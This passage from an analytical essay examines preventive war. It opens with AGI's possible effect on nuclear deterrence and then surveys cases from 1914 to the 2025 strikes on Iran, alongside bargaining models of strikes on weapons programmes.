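Nuclear threats are believable only when a state's most important interests are at stake. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country with AGI could win proxy wars even if every rival kept its deterrent. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it would lose "the power to police the globe" but could still defend its own territory. That would be a serious decline, but not the loss of independence that gives a state the strongest motive for preventive war.

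Even a state that could disarm its rivals might not dominate them. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not fully exploit its early nuclear monopoly, and that it lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology. The nuclear monopoly offers rivals only limited reassurance, because American restraint was a choice, and a state with a decisive advantage in AI might not make the same one.

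### A broken deterrent and the fear of one

An attacker needs much stronger evidence to act than a defender needs to become alarmed. Suppose a new network of sensors gave a state a 20% chance of destroying its rival's entire arsenal. A cautious government would not attack at those odds, but its rival could hardly feel safe, especially if it expected the sensors to improve.

Governments may therefore change their behaviour long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Pimpale expects them to build more weapons, allow themselves less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, firing before the enemy's warheads have landed. Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments might let more people order a launch, or might install automatic systems like the Soviet one. These measures could keep a deterrent working but make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Fearon thinks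 a planned disarming strike is unlikely and worries more that mutual fear in a crisis could lead to pre-emption.

A state's deterrent could also break without alarming the state. If a rival secretly learned to track all of its submarines, the state would not know, so the discovery would give it no motive for a preventive attack.

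## What great powers did when a rival was rising

Fear of decline has led some great powers to war, but other governments foresaw a dangerous decline, discussed an attack and decided against it. The decisions not to attack are at least as informative about how often such fear leads to war.

### Motives, wars and wars that did not happen

Scholars look for the preventive motive in what leaders wrote and said before they decided. Levy treats it as one cause among several, so a historian can look for it in decisions for peace as well as war. Copeland asks whether the state that brought on a major war was strong but declining. Van Evera looks for closing windows of opportunity, including those that leaders only imagined.

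All three depend on documents that can mislead. A leader who wants conquest has a reason to talk about a rival's growth, because doing so makes aggression look defensive. Leaders who have lost a war also have reasons to revise their memories. Advisers may urge an attack for years without persuading the person who decides.

Counting only wars adds another bias, because it can make fear of decline look like a major cause of war even when it made no difference. Suppose a historian studies ten great-power wars and finds that leaders feared decline before eight of them. If leaders had the same fear on 80 occasions in all, it led to war only one time in ten. To judge whether fear made war more likely, the historian also needs to know how often war broke out without it. If leaders did not fear decline on 100 other occasions, and two of those led to war, fear made war five times as likely. If there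 were only 20 such occasions and two wars, fear made no difference.

Levy lists several cases in which states did not fight a preventive war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. In the mid-1930s Britain watched Germany rearm and chose appeasement. Levy thinks it did so mainly because British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary. Scott Silverstone adds that when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936, British leaders feared that even a successful war would leave Europe with an unstable and illegitimate order.

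Statistics could in principle correct for the bias, but Levy points out that the usual data, which measure armies, economies and populations, miss many of the sudden changes that frightened governments. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, for example, it worried about Russia's growing Far Eastern fleet, the fortification of Port Arthur and the completion of the Trans-Siberian railway. The railway would let Russia move troops east faster, which a count of its soldiers would not show.

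### Germany and Russia in 1914

In 1914 Germany had probably the best army in Europe, but Russia was modernising its army and railways and planned to finish by 1917. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a two-front war against Russia and France.

Some German leaders had wanted an early war since at least 1912. In December of that year Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months to prepare the navy. In the spring of 1914 Moltke urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war before Russia finished arming. This comes from Jagow's later account, in which he said that he had refused.

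Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg also feared Russia's growth, but he hoped that Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia without a wider war. He backed Austria in July 1914 knowing that Russia might fight. Van Evera (1984) notes in *Cult of the Offensive* that Bethmann expected a "brief storm", which made the gamble look much less dangerous than it was. In 1918 Bethmann conceded privately that the war had been, in a certain sense, a preventive one.

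Historians still disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia explains the war in 1914. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted war and saw it as a way to dominate Europe, so for him fear of Russia was only one of their motives. Williamson (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, observes that the belief in full German responsibility took hold within weeks of the outbreak and is only now eroding. He recalls that an American historian had first blamed Austria's fear of a Serb empire. Austria's chief of staff had repeatedly proposed war against Serbia. If Austria's fear mattered most, the war still had a preventive motive, but one that had little to do with Russian railways.

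Russia's behaviour is also hard to explain. If time favoured Russia, it should have backed down in July and waited until 1917. Levy asks whether one side misjudged the trend or the two sides were looking at different kinds of power. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, finds that all the great powers of continental Europe viewed 1914 as a favourable moment for war, and considers this a problem for rationalist bargaining theory. Two rivals cannot both be losing ground to each other on the same measure. According to a summary from SIWPS at Columbia University, *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, his explanation is that worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each government's calculations. For example, a government may expect its army to be stronger in three years but doubt that its ally will still be willing to fight.

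The outbreak of war in 1914 is good evidence that fear of decline can push a great power towards war, but weaker evidence for the bargaining models, in which the rising state would willingly make concessions to buy time.

### Britain and the German fleet

Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898, and Britain, which depended on its navy for food and trade, faced a rival that might one day control the North Sea. Some British officials talked of destroying the new fleet while it was small. They had a precedent from 1807, when Britain attacked neutral Denmark and seized its fleet at Copenhagen to keep it from Napoleon. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the navy in 1904, suggested to Edward VII that Britain "Copenhagen" the German fleet. The king reportedly told him he must be mad. In 1905 a junior minister at the Admiralty said publicly that in a war the navy would strike before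 the enemy had read the declaration in the newspapers.

Levy notes that German leaders feared Britain would attack their fleet, as it had attacked Copenhagen in 1807 to seize the Danish fleet. Tirpitz had foreseen a "danger zone", the years in which his fleet would be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself, and he wanted German diplomacy to be cautious until those years had passed. In the models, a rising state is similarly cautious, but the German fleet did a great deal to turn Britain against Germany.

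Britain responded to Germany's naval buildup by building faster. In 1906 it completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own. This reduced Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up, but Britain had more shipyards and could borrow more easily. Its settlements with France and Russia also let it keep more ships at home. Talks on limiting the two fleets failed in 1912, partly because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war. By then Germany was shifting spending back to the army.

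Historians dispute how far Germany drove British policy. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert argued that Fisher's reforms owed more to tight budgets and the older rivalry with France and Russia, while other naval historians have defended the traditional emphasis on Germany. In either case, Britain had an affordable way to stay ahead. A raid on the German fleet would have left the German army intact and the shipyards able to build replacements.

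### Japan in 1941

In July 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from roughly 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. In the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off the oil that Japan's navy depended on.

Japanese leaders argued for months about what to do. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, warned that Japan was getting weaker as its oil ran down and had a chance of success only if it fought soon. Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro tried to arrange a meeting with President Roosevelt. A settlement would have required withdrawal from China, which the army refused, and Konoe resigned in October. His successor's government set a deadline for negotiations and went to war when it passed.

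Few of these leaders believed Japan could defeat the United States outright. They hoped to seize Southeast Asia, fortify it and make the Americans tire of the war. Levy considers this a good example of people taking a big risk because every alternative looked like a loss. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, since neither the army nor the navy would give up its programme of expansion to save the other's.

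Whether to call Japan's attack preventive is disputed, but American policy caused much of Japan's decline. Washington meant the embargo and the naval build-up to restrain Japan, but together they left Japanese leaders a limited time in which they could still fight. Pressure on a rival can therefore lead it to attack before it loses the ability to fight, even when it is already much the weaker side.

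### The American debate, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and its leaders knew the monopoly would not last. The obvious preventive option was to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb or, after the test, before it had many.

A small but prominent group wanted the United States to launch a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, or at least to threaten one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said in September 1945 that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow rejected international control of atomic weapons. According to *Striking First*, Winston Churchill was among the most hawkish advocates, while the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American monopoly to compel the Soviet Union to accept control. In 1948 staff and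 students at the Air War College concluded that attacking before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons appeared to be the only lasting way to make the United States secure. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) links this thinking to the theory of strategic bombing. Air planners saw no complete defence against bombers, so they thought it made sense to destroy them before they took off.

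Pressure for a preventive war against the Soviet Union grew during the Korean War. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called on Americans to become "the first aggressor for peace". President Truman reprimanded him, and the air force removed the head of its university, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week. When Stuart Symington, a senior adviser, proposed a strategy that might end in the atomic bombing of Russia, Truman dismissed it as "malarky".

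Truman's own strategy was less passive than this suggests. In *Making Grand Strategy*, Trachtenberg (1999) draws on his earlier article *A "Wasting Asset"*, named for a nuclear advantage that loses value over time. He argues that NSC-68, the main strategy paper of 1950, is wrongly remembered as a plan for containment. NSC-68 rejected preventive war, but it aimed to build overwhelming strength so that the Soviet Union would retreat without fighting. Paul Nitze, who drafted most of it, later said the strategy accepted a higher risk of general war. The military balance took two years to change, and by then Truman was about to leave office.

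President Eisenhower came closer to considering an attack. In 1953 his advisers rejected a proposal to give Moscow two years to come to terms or face the prospect of general war. In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested provoking a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to menace the United States. The next month Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight, and said he had never raised the question facetiously. But in January 1955 he approved a policy that rejected preventive war and any act intended to provoke one. He kept the option of pre-empting an attack that looked imminent.

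*Striking First* gives figures that help to explain why the two presidents held back.

| Period | American atomic stockpile | What planners knew or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–48 | 9 weapons in July 1946, 50 in July 1948 | In late 1946, only 30 bombers could carry them |
| 1949–50 | About 250 in 1950 | 6 to 8 million casualties and a 30–40% loss of industrial capacity, but no Soviet surrender |
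| 1955 | About 2,000 | 77 million casualties, but no high assurance of destroying Soviet atomic forces |

The United States never had a nuclear monopoly and a decisive arsenal at the same time. Before the Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States had too few nuclear weapons to defeat it, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. By the time the United States had enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union, Soviet atomic bombs could reach America's allies.

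These figures cannot be the whole explanation, because few people knew them. Truman did not learn the size of the stockpile until April 1947 and was shocked at how small it was. Most opponents of preventive war were unaware of the weakness, while some of the keenest advocates knew about it. *Striking First* concludes that the main obstacle was moral, because many policymakers and voters thought such a war would betray American traditions. A Gallup poll in July 1950 found only 14% in favour of declaring war on the Soviet Union.

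The moral objection was probably sincere, but it is hard to separate from practical ones. European allies dreaded a war on their own soil, and nobody knew what to do with a defeated Soviet Union. Eisenhower once said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. The moral objection would have been much harder to sustain if a quick victory with few losses had been possible.

### The Soviet Union under American superiority

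For the first two decades of the nuclear age, the United States could devastate the Soviet Union, which for much of that time could do little direct harm in return. This is the position that should worry a state most, but there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders responded by planning a preventive war. In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Until it succeeded, the Soviet army served as a substitute deterrent, since it could punish an American attack by invading Western Europe.

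Even in the early 1960s the Soviet deterrent was fragile. Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, though American politicians had feared it was ahead. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a small surprise attack, for use if fighting broke out, that might destroy most Soviet long-range nuclear forces. President Kennedy questioned his generals about a first strike but never adopted the plan. In October his deputy defence secretary announced that the American forces left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as strong as the Soviet forces that had launched it. Soviet leaders then knew that Washington no longer believed their boasts about missiles.

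Nikita Khrushchev responded by sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium-range missiles that could not reach the United States from Soviet territory, so moving some to Cuba was a fast and fairly cheap way to threaten American cities. Khrushchev probably had more than one aim, and historians disagree about how much this one mattered to him compared with protecting Cuba from invasion or gaining leverage over Berlin.

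The deployment gave the United States a preventive motive of its own, because American forces could strike the missiles before they were ready to fire. The Joint Chiefs thought the missiles would alter the balance substantially, while Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they would not alter it at all. The Chiefs recommended a large air attack followed by an invasion.

*Striking First* points out that Kennedy's advisers had discussed an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba for some time before they asked for an estimate of what it could achieve. The commander of the tactical air forces told Kennedy that he could promise to destroy at most 90% of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Khrushchev withdrew them in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles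 from Turkey.

An attack on Cuba would have been more dangerous than Kennedy knew. The Soviet Union had tactical nuclear warheads there that American intelligence had not found, and several times as many troops as it had estimated.

The Cuban missile crisis fits Copeland's expectation that a nuclear power worried about its position will risk a crisis before it risks a war. It also shows that repairing a deterrent can be dangerous, because the other side may see the repair as a threat it should remove at once. Afterwards the Soviet Union took the slower route of building long-range missiles at home, and by about 1970 it had as many as the United States. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit missile defences, which might have threatened the deterrents they had just built.

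### Missile defence and the war scare of the early 1980s

The agreement did not end Soviet fears. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme intended to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied that its real purpose was to disarm the Soviet Union. That November American Pershing II missiles began to arrive in West Germany. They could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Despite American denials, Soviet officials believed the missiles could reach Moscow and kill the leadership before it could order retaliation.

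According to a declassified 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB tried to measure the decline with a computer model that scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. The KGB thought a score of about 60 was enough for safety, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

Historians dispute how close this came to war. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger. But the historian Simon Miles argues that the war scare is largely a myth and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise. RYaN is also ambiguous evidence, because its officers had orders to report alarming signs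 whether or not they believed them. Its purpose was to detect an imminent attack, so the danger it created was mistaken pre-emption. Nobody has found a Soviet plan to attack the United States before SDI was ready.

Soviet leaders protected their deterrent in other ways. They put long-range missiles on trucks and trains, brought the Perimeter retaliation system into service, and studied decoys and other countermeasures to SDI. Soviet scientists advised that the countermeasures would cost far less than the defence. Negotiators walked out of arms talks when the Pershings arrived but returned in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev at first would agree to a deal only if it limited SDI, then dropped that condition for medium-range missiles. The treaty of 1987 removed the Pershings along with their Soviet counterparts.

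### Why threatened nuclear powers did not attack

In each of these cases, attacking would not have saved the threatened state. The Soviet Union could not have destroyed enough American weapons in 1950, 1962 or 1983 to escape retaliation, so a preventive war would have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. In terms of the bargaining models, war would have done more harm than any expected decline.

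The Soviet Union also had time to react. American superiority grew over years, much of it in plain view, and SDI would have taken decades. Building more missiles was expensive, but Soviet leaders had good reason to think it would succeed. Levy argues that states are less likely to respond with force to a decline they expect to be temporary.

It is difficult to say which of these reasons mattered more, because they were present together. A threatened state might have attacked if it had time but did not fear retaliation, or if it feared retaliation but was about to lose its deterrent for good. No nuclear power has yet been convinced that a rival would disarm it by a particular date and that it could do nothing to prevent this. The Soviet cases are therefore encouraging about slow and visible threats, but they are much weaker evidence about sudden ones.

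The evidence is also uneven, because historians have far better access to American records than to Soviet ones. A preventive plan known to only a few people in Moscow might still be undiscovered. The record also probably makes such crises look somewhat safer than they were, because if one had ended in nuclear war, there might be few historians left to study it.

### Whether democracies fight preventive wars

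Schweller argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that declining authoritarian states tend to fight preventive wars and democracies never do. He expects declining democracies to accommodate a rising power, arm themselves or form defensive alliances. Britain's response to the United States and Germany fits this well, and so does the American decision of 1955.

The Soviet Union fits Schweller's argument badly. It was authoritarian and at times had good reason to fear for its deterrent, yet it responded much as he expects a democracy to. Nuclear weapons may have mattered more than the type of government.

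The usual counter-examples are Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Israel acted because a large Czech arms sale was about to strengthen Egypt, and Levy adds that its leaders already believed another war was inevitable. The Bush administration argued that Iraq might soon have nuclear weapons. Schweller could reply that his claim concerns rivals of comparable strength, which rules out Iraq and perhaps Egypt. But only a handful of democratic great powers have ever faced a rising rival of similar strength, so even if none of them started a preventive war, that is weak evidence for his claim.

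Democratic leaders have also used preventive reasoning more often than they have acted on it. In a later article, *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy*, Trachtenberg finds such reasoning in Roosevelt's policy before Pearl Harbor, Kennedy's handling of Cuba and the Clinton administration's policy on North Korea. On this evidence, democracy does not stop governments from considering an attack, though it may make them less likely to launch one. Levy notes that democratic leaders are more likely than dictators to lose office after a defeat.

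Public opinion restrains preventive war less than polls on the general principle suggest. Americans preferred deterrence to preventive war by 66% to 25% in a poll taken before the invasion of Iraq, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*. In November 2003, 76% still agreed that the country should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. But support for preventive war rose sharply when pollsters described a specific threat.

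## Attacks on weapons programmes and the problem of hidden progress

Some shifts in power, unlike those caused by population growth, depend on a government's decision, such as whether to build a nuclear weapon. A rival may be able to prevent such a shift without fighting, by threatening to attack any programme it finds. If the threat is credible, it should deter the government from starting a programme, and the rival should not have to attack. Yet states have attacked nuclear programmes more than a dozen times since 1941, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had largely abandoned.

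### Why war needs uncertainty

Debs and Monteiro offer an explanation in *Known Unknowns*, an article from 2014. Their model has a target, which would gain from a new weapon, and a deterrer, which would lose from it. Events happen in this order:

1. The target decides whether to invest in the weapon.
2. The deterrer receives a signal about that decision, but the signal may miss an investment.
3. The deterrer attacks or offers a peaceful settlement.
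4. If there is no war, any investment produces the weapon and power shifts.

Suppose the signal is perfect. If war would harm the deterrer less than the power shift would, it will attack as soon as it sees an investment. The target knows this and does not invest. If war would harm the deterrer more than the shift would, its threat to attack is not credible. The target may then build the weapon, and the deterrer accepts a stronger rival. There is peace in both cases, even though the target could not credibly promise to leave the weapon unused in later bargaining.

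A simplified version with numbers shows how an imperfect signal can lead to war. The weapon would make the target better off by 10 and the deterrer worse off by 10. Building it costs 3. An attack stops the programme and leaves the target worse off by 10. If the target invests, the deterrer finds proof with probability s. If the target does not invest, there is no proof to find.

If the deterrer attacks only when it has proof, investing is worth this much to the target:

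10(1 − s) − 10s − 3 = 7 − 20s

This is negative if s is above 0.35. The deterrer can therefore keep the peace even with quite poor intelligence, as long as it would detect a programme more than 35% of the time.

If s is only 0.2, investing is worth 3 and the target is tempted to invest. The deterrer can no longer treat a lack of proof as reassuring. But if it attacked whenever it lacked proof, the target would never invest, and the attacks would achieve nothing. In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. The deterrer attacks half the time when it has no proof, which leaves the target indifferent about investing. How often the target invests depends on how much the deterrer would lose by attacking.

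| Cost of attacking to the deterrer | How often the target invests | Share of attacks without proof that hit a state that had not invested |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 60% |
| 2 | 24% | 80% |
| 1 | 12% | 90% |

A state with less to lose by attacking will act on weaker suspicion, so more of its attacks are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their fuller model. Even a rational attacker that is well informed about the odds may strike a state it knows is probably innocent, because it thinks the risk of waiting is worse.

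An innocent target could avoid attack by proving its innocence. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that rising states often reassure their rivals in a similar way, and that scholars therefore overrate the danger of power shifts. West Germany accepted limits on its rearmament after 1949 because it feared how France would react. Egypt did little to reassure Israel before the 1956 war, and Fuerst attributes this inaction to Egyptian domestic politics. Reassurance has drawbacks, because inspections that satisfy one enemy may reveal weaknesses to another, and they also show an attacker where the important buildings are.

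### When the doubt is about progress

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the deterrer does not know whether a weapons programme exists. Often, however, a state knows that its rival has a programme but not how far it has progressed. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, point out that the United States was certain in the 1940s that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb. They find some evidence that the United States did not attack partly because it expected the Soviet effort to take much longer than it did. This expectation is a third explanation for American restraint, alongside military weakness and moral objections.

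In this model, a new weapon arrives with some probability in each period. Governments act on the shift in power they expect, so they may attack when no shift was coming and do nothing before a large one. War is more likely if the shift would be large, probable and lasting.

Either state might get the weapon first, which gives both a reason to fight that Fearon's model lacks. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears a bad peace. In this model, a state may also attack because it expects a worse war later. The attacker can also be the state that already has the weapon. Bas and Coe argue that in the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes with muskets attacked tribes without them for preventive reasons, before European traders could arm their enemies.

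In a later article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe consider when to attack. Without a deal, the observing state watches the programme and waits until a bomb seems imminent. An example shows why. Suppose an attack costs the observer 4 and a finished bomb would cost it 10. Each year there is a 10% chance that the programme collapses by itself and a probability h that it produces a bomb. Attacking now costs 4. Waiting a year, and attacking then if the programme is still unfinished, costs on average

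10h + 4(0.9 − h) = 3.6 + 6h.

Waiting is better while h is below about 7%. If the true figure is 20% but intelligence officers estimate 3%, the observer waits and is surprised by the bomb. If they estimate 15% when the programme has stalled, the observer starts an unnecessary war.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* finds that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most dealings between states seeking a bomb and those that might attack them. It also warns that better monitoring may encourage such programmes. One plausible reason is that a state that trusts its intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which makes the early years of a programme safer for the state running it.

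A deal can stop a weapons programme without war, but Bas and Coe expect deals only early, when the work is rudimentary, or late, when the state monitoring the programme believes that success is near. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects to be offered one may refuse an early deal and continue its programme to get better terms.

### What the record of attacks shows

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have done the main statistical work on these attacks. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they compiled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that a state was more likely to do either if it had previously been in violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states had divergent foreign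 policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers.

The finding about retaliation may not apply to nuclear powers, because the study excludes targets that already had the bomb. Most of the attacks also took place during wars, when the victim was already fighting back as hard as it could. And a factor can decide a few important cases without showing up in a statistical average. Fuhrmann himself, surveying the cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, says that the prospect of severe military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared condemnation.

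In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) also studied whether attacks work, examining 16 between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids did less, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi plants survived because the United States did not know they existed. The evidence on peacetime strikes is thin, since Kreps and Fuhrmann counted only two by January 2012, both by Israel.

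The successful attacks came well before a bomb was imminent. This is a problem for a state that waits, as Bas and Coe expect it to. An early strike may need to destroy only one building, but the evidence of a weapons programme will be weak and the legal case poor. If the state waits for better evidence, the programme may spread to several sites. Horschig, in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, finds that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes became more frequent overall between 1942 and 2023.

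### China and the two superpowers

The United States knew in the early 1960s that China was close to building a nuclear bomb. President Kennedy seriously considered using force, and his officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs, according to Fuhrmann. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

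The argument against attacking China's nuclear plants was that it would achieve little. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, estimated that even a successful strike would put the plants out of operation for perhaps four or five years. He also thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance enough to justify the risk of an attack. China could not hit the United States, but it could have responded by attacking Taiwan or widening the war in Vietnam. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack.

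China tested its first bomb the following month. American analysts had thought the test would probably come after the end of the year, and they had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. A strike planned around plutonium might have left the uranium route, which was further along, intact.

The Soviet Union had a stronger motive five years later, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small number of weapons, some of which might have survived an attack. China could also have drawn the Soviet Union into a long land war.

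Historians disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. Border talks opened in October. China took the threat seriously enough to disperse its leaders and dig shelters, and it went on building nuclear weapons. The case fits the view that even a small, unreliable deterrent makes a preventive attack unattractive, though the evidence would look much the same if Moscow had been bluffing.

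### Two reactors that Israel destroyed

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq could do little in response because it was fighting Iran. The reactor was officially civilian and under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Prime Minister Menachem Begin nevertheless argued that Saddam Hussein would have used it to make bombs to destroy Israel.

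The raid closed off one route to a weapon, because France declined to help Iraq rebuild the reactor. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Iraq's earlier work had drifted without firm political backing. After the raid, Saddam committed money and people to enriching uranium, a slower and more difficult method. The effort was wasteful, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

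The raid delayed Iraq by several years if Saddam would have committed to building a bomb anyway, but it helped to create the danger Israel feared if the programme would otherwise have kept drifting. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests the drift would have continued, though nobody can know for how long. Petrovics (2021) argues more generally in *The Right Tool* that scholars who classify such policies only as successes or failures overlook the chance that a policy will encourage what it was meant to prevent.

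In 2007 Israel found that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. According to Fuhrmann, Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but politically damaging. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and were much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel bombed the site in September, before the reactor was running.

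Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities but did not use them. Israel stayed silent about the raid, which made it easier for Syria's government to pretend that little had happened. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor before civil war broke out in 2011. It had relied on North Korea for the first one and had far fewer nuclear scientists than Iraq, so a lack of means may explain this better than a lack of desire.

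### Iraq in 2003 as a mistaken preventive war

American officials were not certain in 2002 that Iraq was building nuclear weapons, but they argued that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. Bush said in October that the country could not wait for a "smoking gun" that might be a mushroom cloud. Iraq had hidden its earlier programme, obstructed inspectors for years and then excluded them from 1998 to 2002. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

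Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 Iraq War to illustrate their model. The United States was so much stronger than Iraq that its leaders expected an easy victory, so they were willing to act on ambiguous evidence. Saddam did not want to look weak to Iran, which discouraged him from dispelling every doubt about his weapons. Iraq could not retaliate against American territory, and it had no nuclear programme for the attack to delay. The war cost the United States far more than its leaders had expected because of the long insurgency that followed the conventional victory.

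The model explains why an attacker might accept a high risk of error, but it explains the timing of the Iraq war less well. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, and two weeks before the invasion the IAEA's director reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. If uncertainty had been the main problem, the United States would have had good reason to let the inspections continue. David Lake, a political scientist and critic of bargaining explanations of the war, argued that both governments misled themselves and made little effort to correct their beliefs. Bush also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, so better information might not have changed his mind.

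Removing Saddam's government ended Iraq's interest in a bomb, but the lesson for other states was ambiguous. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003. North Korea cited Iraq as proof that a country needed a strong deterrent and tested a bomb in 2006.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), thought an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran and because a strike seemed unlikely to work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild. The first reason had weakened by 2025, since Israel and Iran had exchanged direct attacks twice in 2024.

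Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and some at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire ended the fighting after 12 days. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but Iran had enriched uranium to 60% purity, close to the 90% that weapons generally need. Debs and Monteiro model a state's choice as either investing or not investing, which fits this case poorly because Iran had done most of the work needed for a bomb, apparently without deciding to finish one.

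The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and in July 2025 the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. It is unclear what survived. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day Israel attacked, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). IAEA director Rafael Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

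The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended all cooperation with the IAEA after the June war, and later let inspectors into undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the uranium. Iran said in a letter of February 2026 that threats and aggression made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026).

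Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

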